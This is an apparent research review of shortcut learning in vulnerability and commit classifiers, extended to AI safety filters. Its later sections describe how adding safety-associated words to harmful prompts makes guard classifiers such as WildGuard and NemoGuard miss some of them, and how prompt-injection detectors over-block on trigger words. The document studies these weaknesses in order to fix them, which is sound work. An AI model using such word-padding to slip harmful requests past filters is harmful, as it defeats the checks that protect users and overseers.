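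More training data helped only if the labels were good. When the researchers added C and C++ fixes without CVE numbers to the training set, PD-S (lower is better) rose from 0.81 to 0.85 and then 0.90. GLM-4.7, a 355-billion-parameter model they prompted without fine-tuning, had an F1 of 0.61, about the same as the small fine-tuned models.

### How much the strict limit measures

Labelling errors make the 0.5% limit stricter than it looks. In the expert audit, about 7.6% of the commits labelled harmless were security fixes. When a classifier correctly flags one of these, the test counts it as a false alarm.

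Suppose a perfect classifier ranks every real fix above every other commit but can't distinguish recorded fixes from unrecorded ones. The limit lets it flag only 0.5 of those 7.6 percentage points, or about one in fifteen of the unrecorded fixes. It would then find a similar share of the recorded fixes, about 6%, which is a PD-S of 0.94. The largest model does better than this, presumably because fixes with CVE numbers tend to be more conspicuous than unrecorded ones.

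This estimate is rough, because the 7.6% comes from about five commits. If the true figure were 2%, the perfect judge would find 23% of the fixes. Either way, a model that misses 80% of fixes under this limit may judge code better than its miss rate makes it seem. Loose and colleagues likewise call PD-S a conservative estimate.

This problem affects F1 much less. On the CVE-confirmed collection, a perfect judge would score about 0.88, while the best fine-tuned model scored 0.73 and flagging every commit would score 0.49. The models therefore fall well short even after accounting for errors in the labels.

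### Adding the missing context

If a diff shows too little code, adding the right code should help, so for each edited function Loose and colleagues replaced the neighbouring lines with lines logically connected to the edit. One version added the conditions and loops around the edited lines. Two others also added statements that set or use the same variables. In the FFmpeg example, adding those statements restores the earlier call that redirects `ptr`.

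None of these additions consistently improved any model. The 355-billion-parameter model's score fell slightly with them, from 0.61 to 0.58. RepoSPD, which uses code from beyond the edited function, had an F1 0.07 higher than UniXcoder's on CVE-confirmed fixes, but its PD-S was no better than the word counter's. Preparing RepoSPD's input for the broader collection took more than 5,200 hours of processor time.

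### What the misses have in common

Loose and colleagues then examined 200 errors that the largest model made on standard diffs, taking 50 missed fixes and 50 false alarms from each of the two collections. In the broader collection, most of the missed fixes were mislabeled, so the model had been right. In the collection of CVE-confirmed fixes, the diff alone contained no decisive evidence for 54% of the misses.

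For example, one commit to Heimdal, a program that handles network logins, corrects a check in one function to prevent a crash in another function, which the commit doesn't change. A reader who sees only the diff can't tell that the check matters for security.

Conversely, most of the model's false alarms that were not labelling errors contained a familiar security pattern that the experts judged impossible to exploit. Many were fixes for crashes found by fuzzing, which feeds a program large amounts of unusual input. An added length check, for example, looks much the same whether or not an attacker can control the length.

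Some false alarms were unrecorded security fixes, which were more common among the false alarms than among harmless commits in general. The model had therefore learned something about security-relevant code, but it could not identify which changes protect against a real attack.

This supports an alternative to the shortcut explanation. When the diff doesn't contain enough information to determine the label, a model that judges only the code also fails, so a model that relies on the commit message isn't ignoring better evidence.

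The failed attempts to add context are evidence against this account, but they don't disprove it. The connected lines all came from the edited functions, but whether an attacker can reach a flaw often depends on code elsewhere. RepoSPD does include code from elsewhere, but it may select the wrong code, or its small model may be unable to use it. Loose and colleagues report that their experts spent most of their time recovering this sort of context. Testing how often experts are right when they see only the diff would set a realistic target for the models.

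### The same problem in single functions

Researchers have spent longer studying a related task, finding vulnerable functions. The classifier receives a single function, without a commit message, and predicts whether it contains a vulnerability. If misleading commit messages were the only obstacle, these classifiers should learn to recognize the vulnerabilities themselves.

Risse, Liu and Böhme (2025), in *Top Score on the Wrong Exam*, checked whether the task is possible. They drew 100 functions labelled vulnerable from each of three popular datasets, and two security researchers reviewed each function along with the commit that fixed it. Only 151 of the 300 were vulnerable, and the reviewers needed information from outside the function to confirm each one.

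One of the functions, from the machine-learning library TensorFlow, divides by a number it receives from elsewhere. It crashes if that number is zero, but its callers might all rule out zero already. The reviewers also tried to invent a surrounding program that would make each of 90 functions labelled secure dangerous, and they succeeded for 82.

A function's code can still hint at a flaw. Code that divides without checking the divisor is riskier on average than code that checks, so a classifier can legitimately do better than chance without being able to prove a flaw exists. But it's hard to see how such hints could produce a nearly perfect score, and published classifiers had reached an F1 of 0.96 on one of the datasets.

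Risse and colleagues looked for easier cues by training a simple classifier whose only input was how often each word occurred in a function. The last column of the table shows the score a program would get by flagging every function as vulnerable, calculated from the share of vulnerable functions in each dataset.

| Dataset | Best published F1 | F1 from word counts | F1 from flagging every function |
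|---|---|---|---|
| BigVul | 0.96 | 0.86 | 0.09 |
| Devign | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.65 |
| DiverseVul | 0.48 | 0.11 | 0.10 |

The clearest case is BigVul, where word counts come close to the best published result even though they cannot represent the order of operations. On Devign, F1 is uninformative because flagging everything scores higher than using word counts. Accuracy is more useful there: word counts reach 63%, compared with 68% for the best published model and 52% for always answering "secure". On DiverseVul, word counts achieve almost nothing, so the better classifiers must be using something else.

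Risse and colleagues caution that they have not proved that the published models rely on such cues. Their word counter, like the message-only classifiers, shows what a model could learn from the data.

### Changing the style of the code

In an earlier paper, *Broken Promises* (2023), Imgrund, Ganz and colleagues tested trained models directly. They trained several classifiers on BigVul, then altered the test functions without changing what the functions do. The mildest change was to run the code through an automatic formatter, which alters spacing and line breaks to match the style of a company such as Google or Mozilla.

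The researchers measured balanced accuracy, which averages the share of vulnerable functions and the share of clean functions that a model classifies correctly, so guessing gives 50%. CodeT5+, a code model with about 220 million parameters, fell from 94.6% to about 59% after the code was reformatted. LineVul, a classifier built for this task, fell from 93.1% to between 58% and 59%. Both fell to roughly chance when the researchers also gave the variables random names.

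Spacing and line breaks don't affect whether C code is safe, but they differ between projects. Imgrund and colleagues suggest that style predicts the label because some projects contribute more vulnerable functions than others. Randomizing names is a less clean test for shortcuts, since a good name can also help a model that is analyzing what the code does.

The researchers found another cue in a function from the PHP programming language. LineVul correctly classified the function as vulnerable, but its explanation pointed to an unrelated line that creates a small table of numbers. Three tokens from that line occurred together in 198 vulnerable functions in the training set and only 67 clean ones. After slight changes to the code's style and number formatting, LineVul classified the same flawed function as clean.

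Training the models on uniformly formatted code raised their scores on restyled functions to between 66% and 69%, still far below the original figures. Formatting hardly affected older networks that receive code as a graph, but they scored only a little over 60% to begin with.

### Telling a flaw from its repair

These models are now old and small. Huang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Do Fine-Tuned LLMs Understand Vulnerabilities?*, tested five newer ones with about 7 to 8 billion parameters. They built two collections, each containing the same 24,747 vulnerable functions. One adds 19,418 repaired versions of vulnerable functions, and the other adds the same number of unrelated harmless functions. A model that recognises flaws should do well on both collections, but one that recognises only the kind of code in which flaws occur should fail on the repaired versions.

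Each model was fine-tuned either on the labels alone or on labels with reasoning. A stronger model wrote the reasoning after it was given the correct label and the developer's commit message. The table shows the results for Qwen3-8B.

| Harmless functions in training | Taught with reasoning | Harmless functions in the test | Vulnerable functions flagged | Harmless functions flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
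| Unrelated | No | Unrelated | 84% | 23% |
| Unrelated | No | Repaired | 97% | 94% |
| Unrelated | Yes | Repaired | 63% | 60% |
| Repaired | No | Repaired | 72% | 62% |
| Repaired | Yes | Repaired | 49% | 43% |

The model separates vulnerable functions from unrelated code fairly well, but it flags nearly every repaired function. The other four models behave similarly. Huang and colleagues call this the "Semantic Trap".

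The 94% probably overstates the problem. The two collections share their vulnerable functions, but the same model flagged 84% of the vulnerable functions in one test and 97% in the other, so the tests must contain different ones. Many functions in the second test were therefore probably in the training data, and the model may have memorised them. It would then also tend to flag a repaired version that differs by a line or two.

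The fourth row avoids this difficulty and is more informative. The researchers trained the model on vulnerable and repaired versions of the same functions, so it could not rely on differences in subject matter. It still flagged 62% of the repaired functions, compared with 72% of the vulnerable ones. Removing the subject-matter cue did little to teach the model to tell vulnerable code from repaired code.

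Reasoning cuts the share of repaired functions wrongly flagged as vulnerable from 94% to 60%, but mostly because the model flags fewer functions of either kind. The share of vulnerable functions flagged falls almost as much, so the gap between the two shares, which indicates how well the model tells the two kinds of function apart, grows only from about 3 percentage points to 4. Huang and colleagues also report that models taught with reasoning missed more vulnerabilities and often misread the order in which code runs.

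Harmless edits, such as new variable names or extra spaces, did affect those models less. Their F1 mostly changed by about one point or less, while models trained only on labels lost 4 to 7 points. Even that loss is much smaller than the drop of about 35 points in the 2023 experiment, though the two studies used different data and measures.

No classifier could get a perfect score on repaired functions. Risse and colleagues found that many functions labelled vulnerable had changed only because a fix elsewhere required it, so the old and new versions are equally safe. A classifier that receives a whole diff has the advantage of being able to compare the old code with the new.

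### When the model remembers the answer

A large pretrained model may already know the information in a commit message even when the message is hidden. Loose and colleagues gave bare diffs to Claude Opus 4.7, a general-purpose model from Anthropic, without web access, and it repeatedly replied with the correct CVE number or commit identifier. It must have learned these from its pretraining data, which can include the project's code, the commit itself and public discussion of the flaw.

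A model with this knowledge can label a fix correctly without working out what the edit does. Its score is then a poor measure of how well it would detect silent fixes, which have less public documentation. The problem doesn't affect CodeBERT or CodeT5-Large, whose pretraining data contained no C or C++ code. It very likely affects the larger models, so some of the improvement with size may come from memorization. Loose and colleagues therefore treat the large models' results as upper limits.

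Testing on fixes published after a model's training data ends would avoid this. For GLM-4.7, their CVE-confirmed collection contained only 18.

### What stronger models and agents can do

The low scores above belong to classifiers that receive a diff or a single function. Current AI agents, which can search a whole repository and test their conclusions, are far better at finding flaws. In *SoK*, Lbath, Suri and colleagues (2026) reviewed the published evidence and found that by October 2025 agents could discover, confirm and patch vulnerabilities in real software without human help. Within months, models that anyone can download performed comparably at discovery and confirmation.

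*OpenAI's upcoming AI model built 948 working Linux root exploits* (Markovic, 2026) reports that an OpenAI system has since produced 948 working attacks on the Linux kernel in one run costing $1.2 million, and wrote a patch for each flaw. People were already discussing a third of the flaws in public, according to *OpenAI says its cyber model found and patched nearly 1000 Linux kernel security issues* (Fadilpašić, 2026).

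A working attack is much stronger evidence than a correct label, because a model can't produce one by recognising a project's formatting. These results also fit the view that the classifiers lacked necessary information, but they can't confirm it, because the agents use much more capable models and also see more code.

Even strong models miss many possible flaws. *AI vulnerability models find almost no common flaws* (Mitchell, 2026) describes how the security company Echo had three such models search the same code from three open-source projects. After Echo removed duplicates and false alarms, 121 possible flaws remained. Of these, 100 were found by only one model, and just one was found by all three.

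Recognising a fix among ordinary commits is a different task from finding a flaw. *Beyond a Single Commit* (2026) describes language models as effective at separating vulnerability-related commits from irrelevant ones, but still prone to inventing facts and making reasoning errors. A freely available model also picked out Mozilla's disguised fixes, which suggests that current models are not greatly hindered when a commit message doesn't mention the vulnerability.

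*Favia* (Storhaug, Sun and Li, 2026) measures how much repository access helps. Its agent receives the public description of a vulnerability and decides whether a given commit fixes it. The agent can take up to 20 steps to search and open files as they were before the commit. This task is easier than spotting a silent fix because the agent knows which flaw to look for.

The agent's best F1 was 0.87 when the alternatives were randomly chosen commits, but 0.56 when the candidates were the ten commits that an existing tool ranked as most similar to the description. The agent accepted 98% of the true fixes among those candidates, but only 39% of the commits it accepted were true fixes. Exploring the repository helped, since a method that used the same language model without doing so had a precision of 29%.

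The models in this experiment are well behind today's best. Storhaug and colleagues used another language model to sort the agent's mistakes. It attributed more than 85% of them to superficial resemblance between the commit and the description or to misreading the flaw's cause, and few to failing to find the relevant files.

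## Why training settles on the message

Loose and colleagues' classifiers learn little about judging code, even when code is all they receive. When they also receive the message, they lean on it heavily, at least in new projects. Research on shortcut learning offers an explanation, which comes down to four premises when applied to commits:

1. In the training data, the message predicts the label.
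2. The message is easier for the model to use than the code.
3. Once the message explains most of the labels, training puts little pressure on the model to learn from the code.
4. The model therefore fails on commits whose messages reveal nothing.

The first premise is well supported, since a classifier that reads only commit messages reaches an F1 of 0.86 on random splits. The other three premises need separate evidence.

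### A preference for simple features

*The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) measured how strongly networks prefer simple features. It defines a feature's simplicity by the boundary needed to separate the two classes. One straight line is enough if all positive examples lie on one side and all negative ones on the other. If the classes alternate in bands, the boundary needs several pieces, and the feature counts as more complex.

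One of their datasets joins a handwritten digit to a photograph of a vehicle. Zeros always appear with cars and ones with trucks, so either half is enough to classify the picture. After training four standard image networks on these pictures, the researchers randomly swapped one half between pictures, much like swapping messages between commits. Swapping the digits reduced the networks' accuracy to chance, while swapping the vehicles had no effect. Yet one of these networks told cars from trucks with 95.4% accuracy when trained on the vehicles alone.

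The networks still preferred the simple feature when it was less reliable. In another dataset, a simple feature predicted 95% of the labels, and each of several complex features predicted all of them. The networks used only the simple feature and scored about 95%. When the researchers removed it, the same networks learned the complex features and scored 100%.

Commit classifiers differ from Shah and colleagues' models in two ways. Their preference for the simpler input, the message, is less extreme, since on random splits CodeBERT finds more fixes when it has the code as well as the message. And removing the message does not make them learn the code well, especially in new projects. Shah and colleagues built their complex features to be learnable, but nobody knows whether the diffs are learnable too.

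### Predictive features and available ones

In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) distinguish a feature's *predictivity*, how reliably it indicates the label, from its *availability*, how easily a model can extract and use it. They generated data in which a core feature was right 90% of the time and a shortcut was right less often, for example 85% of the time. When they made the 85% shortcut more available by multiplying its signal by 64, networks relied on it more than a statistically ideal classifier would. Adding layers increased this bias, while linear models, which only add up weighted inputs, showed little of it.

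The word counter from the commit experiments is a linear model. It too performs as well on the message alone as on the whole commit, and much worse on code. This suggests that predictivity accounts for much of the message's advantage, since the words in a message predict the label better than the words in a diff. The neural networks might still have a further bias toward the message, but the word counter's results can't show whether they do, because it has no way to represent what the code does.

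Lovering, Jha and colleagues ran the closest equivalent experiment on fine-tuned language models in *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models* (2021). They measured a feature's extractability by how much data and effort a classifier needs to detect it. They then varied the number of counterexamples, which are training cases where the misleading cue appears without the feature that determines the label.

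In their artificial task, the input was a sequence of ten numbers and the cue was the presence of the number 2. When the real rule was equally easy (the sequence contains a 1), the network learned to ignore the cue with counterexamples making up 0.1% of its training data. When the rule was that the first and last numbers match, it kept making mistakes even with a large share of counterexamples. The researchers found the same tendency when fine-tuning models such as BERT on 20 sets of English sentences. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023) extends the finding to models trained by reward.

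For commits, the matching counterexample is a harmless change whose message sounds like a security fix. Keyword labelling tends to record such a commit as a fix, which turns an example that would teach a model to distrust the message into one that encourages the model to trust it.

### How the message reduces the gradient for code

The third premise concerns the arithmetic of training. Suppose a simple classifier gives each commit the score

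s = w_m · m + w_c · c

where *m* and *c* are numbers describing the message and the code, and the two weights are what it learns. It converts the score into a probability, p = 1 / (1 + e^−s). For a commit labelled as a fix, the logistic loss is −log p, and its gradient for the code weight is

∂L/∂w_c = −(1 − p) · c

The factor 1 − p is the prediction's remaining error. Each commit changes the code weight in proportion to this error, regardless of whether the message or the code reduced it.

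The table shows this pull for a security fix while the code weight is still zero.

| Score from the message | Probability of "security fix" | Error | Pull on the code weight, compared with an undecided model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (undecided) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.24 |
| 4 | 0.982 | 0.018 | 0.036 |
| −2 (the message sounds harmless) | 0.12 | 0.88 | 1.8 |

When the message score is 4, the code weight gets about 1/28 of the gradient it would get in an undecided model. The gradient never reaches zero, but a training run has a limited number of steps, so it may end before the model learns much from the code.

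The last row represents a silent fix, which pulls harder on the model's weights than any other commit. If 950 of 1,000 fixes have a message score of 4 and the other 50 are silent fixes with a score of −2, their errors add up to about 61, compared with 500 for an undecided model. The silent fixes account for 72% of the 61. A few correctly labelled silent fixes can therefore supply much of the remaining pressure to learn the code. If a keyword filter replaces them with openly described fixes, the total drops to 18. If the collector instead labels them harmless, they pull the code weight in the wrong direction.

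*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the name "gradient starvation" for this effect, with frequent features slowing the learning of rarer ones. Pezeshki and colleagues gave it a more general form in *Gradient Starvation* (2020). Let s₁ be the strength of the stronger of two features and z₂* the trained model's response to the weaker one. They prove that

dz₂* / d(s₁²) < 0

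so strengthening the first feature reduces what the model finally learns of the second. The proof covers two linked features in a very wide network, which they approximate as linear, trained with cross-entropy, the general name for the logistic loss.

Their experiments go beyond these conditions. In one, a network had to separate the digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9. Colour matched the label 80% to 90% of the time in training but only 10% of the time in the test. The network scored 23.7% on the test, while one trained on grey digits scored 73.0%, close to the 75% maximum set by deliberately noisy labels. So the network could learn the shapes, but training on coloured digits kept it from relying on them.

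The researchers then added a penalty on large output scores, which they call spectral decoupling. The network could no longer get the error close to zero using colour alone, so the shapes kept receiving gradient, and the test score rose to 68.4%. That result is somewhat inflated because they had used the test data to choose the training settings, as was customary for this task. The corrected network still learned the colour cue, but it also learned the shapes.

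The paper illustrates the difference with a chess book in which a red arrow marks the best move. A network can learn to follow the arrows or to play chess, and either way it will reproduce every move in the book. Following the arrows is a problem only because the network then gets no further training signal to learn chess. Similarly, a commit classifier that uses messages could still find silent fixes if it had also learned to judge code.

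### Reliance without starvation

A model can end up relying on the message without any starvation. Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, analyse linear networks trained with squared error, where the features don't compete for gradient in this way. The neural tangent kernel (NTK) in the title describes how training on one example changes a network's output on others. It splits learning into separate directions, and the error left in direction *i* after time *t* is

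e^(−ηλᵢt)

times the starting error, where η is the learning rate and λᵢ is the direction's eigenvalue. If one eigenvalue is ten times another, 63% of the error in the slower direction remains when the error in the faster one has fallen to 1%. Lim and colleagues show that shortcuts have large eigenvalues when most of the training examples contain them.

The shortcut also keeps a larger influence after training has finished. In the simplest case, where the groups of examples point in unrelated directions and their centres have length 1, the final weight for a group is

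π / (v + π)

where π is the group's share of the data and *v* is the average variance within groups. Suppose openly described fixes make up 45% of a collection and silent ones 5%, with harmless commits divided the same way. If *v* is 1, the weights are 0.31 for the features of the open fixes and 0.05 for those of the silent ones. If *v* is close to zero, both weights are close to 1.

These are the best weights a linear model can have for that training data, and the model does badly only when silent fixes become more common than they were in training. This also qualifies Hermann and colleagues' finding that linear models are nearly unbiased, because their proof assumes very little variance within each class. Lim and colleagues find that the preference can persist even with the spectral decoupling penalty.

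### Inputs with two parts

A commit has two parts, the message and the code change. Researchers have studied a similar imbalance in networks that combine inputs such as sound and video. *Characterizing and Overcoming the Greedy Nature of Learning* (Wu, Jastrzębski and colleagues, 2022) proposes the "greedy learner hypothesis", that a network comes to rely on whichever input it learns from fastest and then stops learning to use the other.

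They tested it on networks with one branch for each input and connections between the branches. To measure how much a branch depended on the other input, they replaced the information from the other branch with its average and recorded the relative loss of accuracy. In a network that recognises hand gestures, the colour branch lost 63% of its accuracy without the depth images, while the depth branch lost 1% without the colour images. Adjusting the training so that the network learned more from the neglected input improved results on three datasets.

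A rough equivalent for CodeBERT on random splits compares F1 scores from separately trained models. The model trained without the message scores 27% lower than the one trained on whole commits, and the model trained without the code scores 2% lower. The imbalance looks similar to the one Wu and colleagues found, but their result is better evidence of what a network uses because they altered a single trained network.

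*Modality Competition* (2022) explains mathematically why a network trained on several inputs can do worse than the best network trained on just one. CodeT5-Large shows this pattern in new projects, where it finds fewer fixes from whole commits than from messages alone. However, the theory concerns networks that process each input separately and combine the results late, while CodeT5-Large reads the message and diff as one text. *The Illusion of Balanced Multimodal Sentiment Analysis* (2026) cites a theoretical result that learning from one input early in training can leave a lasting bias, which adjusting the gradients does not fully correct.

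### A contest between 37 features

None of these theories predicts which of two cues in a text a language model will use. An informal experiment from 2026 investigated this by training classifiers on data in which two features always occurred together, such as Spanish code in one class and English prose in the other. It then tested them on Spanish prose and English code. A classifier that had learned the language would put Spanish prose with the Spanish code, and one that had learned to recognise code would put it with the English prose.

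The experiment covered 37 features, from capital letters and emotional tone to lying and harmful advice, which formed 663 usable pairs. Each pair can be combined in two ways (for example, Spanish code against English prose, or English code against Spanish prose), which gave 1,326 contests. Most of the work used Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model. The experimenter either fine-tuned the whole model or trained a probe, a simple linear classifier that reads the model's internal activations and leaves the model unchanged.

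A single number per feature, its strength, was enough to predict most results. The margin by which a classifier prefers feature A to feature B is roughly

strength(A) − strength(B)

much as the difference between two chess ratings predicts a game. To check this, the experimenter left out one pair at a time, estimated the strengths from all the others and predicted the winner of the missing pair. The prediction was right for 92.4% of pairs with fine-tuning and 96.5% with probes.

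Language and "leetspeak", which replaces letters with digits, were among the strongest features. Lying, harmfulness, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false claim) and a writer's references to being an AI were among the weakest. Putting a lie in every sentence of a passage helped only a little. In a larger model, with 27 billion parameters, fine-tuning strengthened the safety-related features, harmfulness most of all.

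Naming the intended feature also helped. The basic prompt asked only whether a passage belonged to category X or Y. When the prompt instead described the feature and said to ignore everything else, fine-tuned classifiers relied more on that feature in the large majority of cases, while the probes barely changed. A commit classifier built on a model that follows instructions could likewise be told to judge the edit and ignore the message. CodeBERT with a classification head cannot take instructions this way.

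Counterexamples also worked, and their number mattered more than their share of the data. In another test, the training set also included one of the two missing combinations, labelled by the weaker feature. This corrected the classifier on the other missing combination in 69% of cases. Most of the failures involved safety-related behaviours such as lying.

The author thinks it more likely than not that at least one conclusion is wrong, but puts the chance that the overall story is right at around 80%. An AI system carried out most of the experiments, and nobody reviewed its code in detail. The author's main worry is the data, since language models wrote and checked the passages. Giving each feature a single strength also doesn't fully explain which one wins. For some pairs, such as sycophancy and hedging, the other feature won when the correlation between them was reversed.

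### Describing a winner and predicting one

The contest results predict outcomes only for features that have already competed. Neither "sounds like a security fix" nor "repairs a flaw" was among the 37 features, and real commits rarely contain two cues that always agree. Placing the message and the code on such a scale would require running the contests with commits.

More general measures of availability give conflicting answers. In one of Hermann and colleagues' experiments, a network relied more on whichever shape took up more of the picture. By that measure, a classifier should rely more on the code, because a typical diff is far longer than its message. The security meaning of a diff is plausibly harder to extract, but nobody has measured this for these models. The argument also becomes circular if availability is inferred from the reliance it is meant to explain. With real photographs,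 networks rely on the background more than its predictivity justifies, and Hermann and colleagues conclude from this that the background is more available than the bird.

Being easy to detect isn't enough either. In *Measuring and Mitigating Shortcut Reliance in Language Models with Probe-Based Representation Entanglement*, Singh (2026) fine-tuned two models with about a billion parameters each to judge whether film reviews were positive. In one version of the training data, negative reviews were in capitals and positive ones in lower case. In another, positive reviews began with "Speaker 1:" and negative ones with "Speaker 2:". Both cues are obvious, and a probe could easily recover the speaker label from the models' activations.

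When 99% of the training reviews contained the cue, capitals reduced accuracy on reviews without it much more than speaker labels did. On those reviews, Gemma 3 1B scored 91.8% after unbiased training, 84.2% after training with speaker labels, and 60.2% after training with capitals. Singh found that reliance on the cue tracked the angle between the model's internal directions for the cue and for sentiment. That angle is measured in the fine-tuned model, so it helps diagnose a shortcut but doesn't predict one beforehand. The experiments used a single random seed.

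Lovering and colleagues' method comes closest to a real prediction because it measures extractability before fine-tuning on the biased data. For commits, it would test how easily CodeBERT can learn to detect a security-sounding message and, separately, a security repair in the code. The second test needs commits whose code reliably shows the repair, which existing collections don't guarantee.

### Rival explanations

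The fourth premise implies that classifiers will fail on silent fixes. Loose and colleagues expect their classifiers to fail on these fixes, but they did not test whole-commit models on them. Failure would not by itself confirm the shortcut explanation, because several other explanations also predict it, though their predictions differ in other cases.

| Explanation | Distinctive prediction | Evidence so far |
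|---|---|---|
| The message starves the code of gradient | A model trained on whole commits judges code worse than one trained on code alone | Not tested |
| Researchers made the labels from messages | The message's lead shrinks when labels come from elsewhere | The message still leads in Cui and colleagues' data |
| The diff lacks the evidence | Removing the message does not help, and experts who see only the diff miss the same fixes | The first part holds; the second is not tested |
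| Pretraining favoured messages | Pretraining on C and C++ code improves the code-only results | No measurable gain |
| The input limit cut off the code | A longer input improves the code-only results | No measurable gain |

Labeling commits by keywords in their messages can explain only part of the message's advantage over the code. This explanation overlaps with the shortcut explanation, because keyword labels make the message more predictive and remove the commits that would have kept pushing the model to learn from the code.

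Missing evidence in the diff best explains why models do so badly in new projects even without the commit message. Gradient starvation cannot explain why a code-only model fails, because that model never saw messages in training. But both accounts could be true, since a diff may lack the evidence needed to recognise some fixes, while the message keeps a model from learning to recognise the others.

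**Pretraining** may widen the gap between messages and diffs, but it isn't needed to produce one, since the word counter favors messages without any pretraining. CodeBERT and CodeT5-Large were pretrained on CodeSearchNet, which contains natural-language descriptions but no C or C++ code, so they would probably start out better at reading a commit message than a C diff. However, a version of CodeBERT with additional C++ pretraining did no better on diffs. Repeating the comparison on Java or Python, which CodeSearchNet does cover, would be a better test.

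Truncated input is the explanation with the least support. Cutting the largest fine-tuned model's input to 512 tokens changed its average scores by less than a third of the usual variation between runs.

The most useful missing experiment would compare two copies of the same model, one trained on whole commits and the other on diffs alone. Both would judge a mix of harmless commits and fixes that experts can recognise from the diff. The whole-commit model would receive each diff with a bland but accurate message, so that its input still looked normal. If it did clearly worse than the diff-only model, the message would have interfered with learning or using the code. If both did equally badly, the message would not be the cause. The model's ability or its training data would be a more likely one, since experts had already confirmed that the diffs contained enough evidence.

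## Safety classifiers: where the diagnosis carries over

Little in the explanation for commit classifiers is specific to code. Any classifier trained on labelled text could develop the same fault under these conditions:

1. In the training data, a cue goes along with the label.
2. The cue is easier to learn than the content the classifier is meant to judge.
3. In use, the cue can be missing or false.
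4. In the worst case, the party being judged writes the cue.

A classifier will probably learn a cue that is both predictive and easy to learn, but this does harm only if the cue sometimes misleads. The shortcut becomes more dangerous under a fourth condition, when someone who would gain from a wrong verdict controls the cue. The hospital's mark on an X-ray is a shortcut that doesn't meet this condition. Commits can meet all four because developers write their own commit messages, although a developer who hides a security fix usually wants to protect users, unlike someone trying to get a harmful request past a filter.

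There is some reason to expect the second condition to hold for safety, since harmfulness and lying were among the weakest of the 37 features in the informal contests.

### Question words in harmless prompts

A prompt classifier screens requests before a language model answers them. In *Shortcut Learning in Safety*, Tasawong, Laosaengpha and colleagues (2025) tested six of these classifiers and focused on WildGuard, a 7-billion-parameter model with public training data. Its developers used language models to generate many of the training prompts, and generated text tends to be repetitive. Typically, the safe prompts were questions and the harmful ones were instructions to write or create something.

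The researchers measured how strongly each word goes with a label by its local mutual information:

LMI(w, y) = p(w, y) · log( p(y | w) / p(y) )

Here p(w, y) is how often word *w* occurs with label *y*, p(y | w) is the share of the word's occurrences that have that label, and p(y) is the label's overall share. The logarithm is positive if the word makes the label more likely than usual, and multiplying by p(w, y) gives more weight to common words.

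Suppose half of all the words in a collection come from safe prompts. A word that makes up 1% of the text and appears in safe prompts 90% of the time scores 0.009 × ln 1.8, or about 0.005. A word that makes up 0.01% of the text and appears only in safe prompts scores about 0.00007, even though it predicts the label perfectly. The measure therefore picks out cues that would help a model classify many training examples. In WildGuard's data, the question mark and common question words had some of the five highest scores for the safe label.

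This shows only that the cue was available. To test whether classifiers used it, the researchers gave WildGuard and another classifier, NemoGuard, meaningless strings of words. Both generally flagged more strings as the number of words associated with harm increased, but not as the number of random words increased. The researchers also added words associated with safety to 683 harmful prompts. WildGuard then missed 20 of the prompts and NemoGuard missed 135. Based on their usual recall on these prompts, they would have missed about 5 and 40 without the added words, so the words changed roughly 2% of WildGuard's verdicts and 14% of NemoGuard's.

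WildGuard has more trouble with harmless prompts. The table shows its results on six test sets and the share of words in their safe prompts that WildGuard's training data associates with each label. In its safe training prompts, those shares were 33% and 17%.

| Test set | Words associated with "safe" | Words associated with "harmful" | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest | 29% | 13% | 98.4% | 91.5% |
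| WildGuardTest | 18% | 28% | 92.6% | 85.1% |
| OR-Bench | 15% | 30% | 39.9% | 99.2% |
| ToxicChat | 11% | 24% | 57.4% | 91.2% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 7% | 26% | 58.2% | 95.8% |
| JailbreakBench | 4% | 31% | 68.8% | 99.0% |

Tasawong and colleagues attribute the difference between XSTest and OR-Bench to keywords, because the safe prompts in XSTest use words similar to those in the training data. The top two rows fit this explanation, but in the other four, precision rises as the share of safe-sounding words falls, the opposite of what the explanation predicts. Precision also depends on how many of the test prompts are harmful and how hard the safe ones are to classify. OR-Bench was built to expose needless refusals, and five of the six classifiers had their lowest precision on it, so WildGuard's keywords can explain only part of its 39.9% precision.

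The harmful prompts in XSTest provide stronger evidence that WildGuard doesn't rely on keywords alone. About 36% of their words are associated with safety in WildGuard's training data, a higher share than in the set's safe prompts. A classifier that only counted such words would have missed most of these harmful prompts, but WildGuard caught 91.5% of them.

The researchers then tried to subtract the keywords' influence, using a method called counterfactual inference:

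f_CFI(X) = f(X) − α · λ · f(do(X))

The model's raw score for a prompt is f(X), and do(X) is the same prompt with its words in random order, which removes the sentence structure but keeps the keywords. The weight λ depends on the share of keywords in the prompt, and α sets the strength of the correction. Suppose λ is 0.4, α is 1, and a prompt's raw score is 2, where any score above zero counts as harmful. If the shuffled version scores 3, the corrected score is 0.8, so the prompt is still classified as harmful. If the shuffled version scores 6, the corrected score is −0.4, so the prompt is not classified as harmful.

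The table gives WildGuard's averages over the six test sets, with the correction at full strength.

| Influence subtracted | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.6% | 69.2% | 79.6% |
| Words associated with harm | 86.3% | 75.0% | 80.2% |
| Words associated with safety | 95.0% | 65.1% | 77.2% |

Each correction involves a tradeoff between missed harm and false alarms. The method reduces the model's reliance on keywords but does not teach it anything about intent. Shuffling a prompt leaves in legitimate evidence of harm, such as the name of a weapon or a victim, so the correction subtracts that evidence along with the shortcut.

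### Harmless text that resembles an attack

A prompt injection is text meant to make an AI system follow an attacker's instructions instead of its developer's. It can be in a user's message or hidden in a web page that the system reads. Developers train detectors to block such text, but *InjecGuard* (2024) reported that even advanced detectors had learned to use certain trigger words as a shortcut for detecting injections, so they blocked harmless sentences containing those words.

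Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*, write the condition for such a shortcut as

I(φ(x); z) ≫ I(intent(x); z)

where φ(x) is a surface feature of the prompt, z is its label, and I, the mutual information, measures how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. Taken literally, the condition cannot hold when the labels are correct. Intent then determines the label, and no surface feature can be more informative than that. The formula makes more sense if it refers to what a model can easily extract from the prompt, which is the difference between predictivity and availability again.

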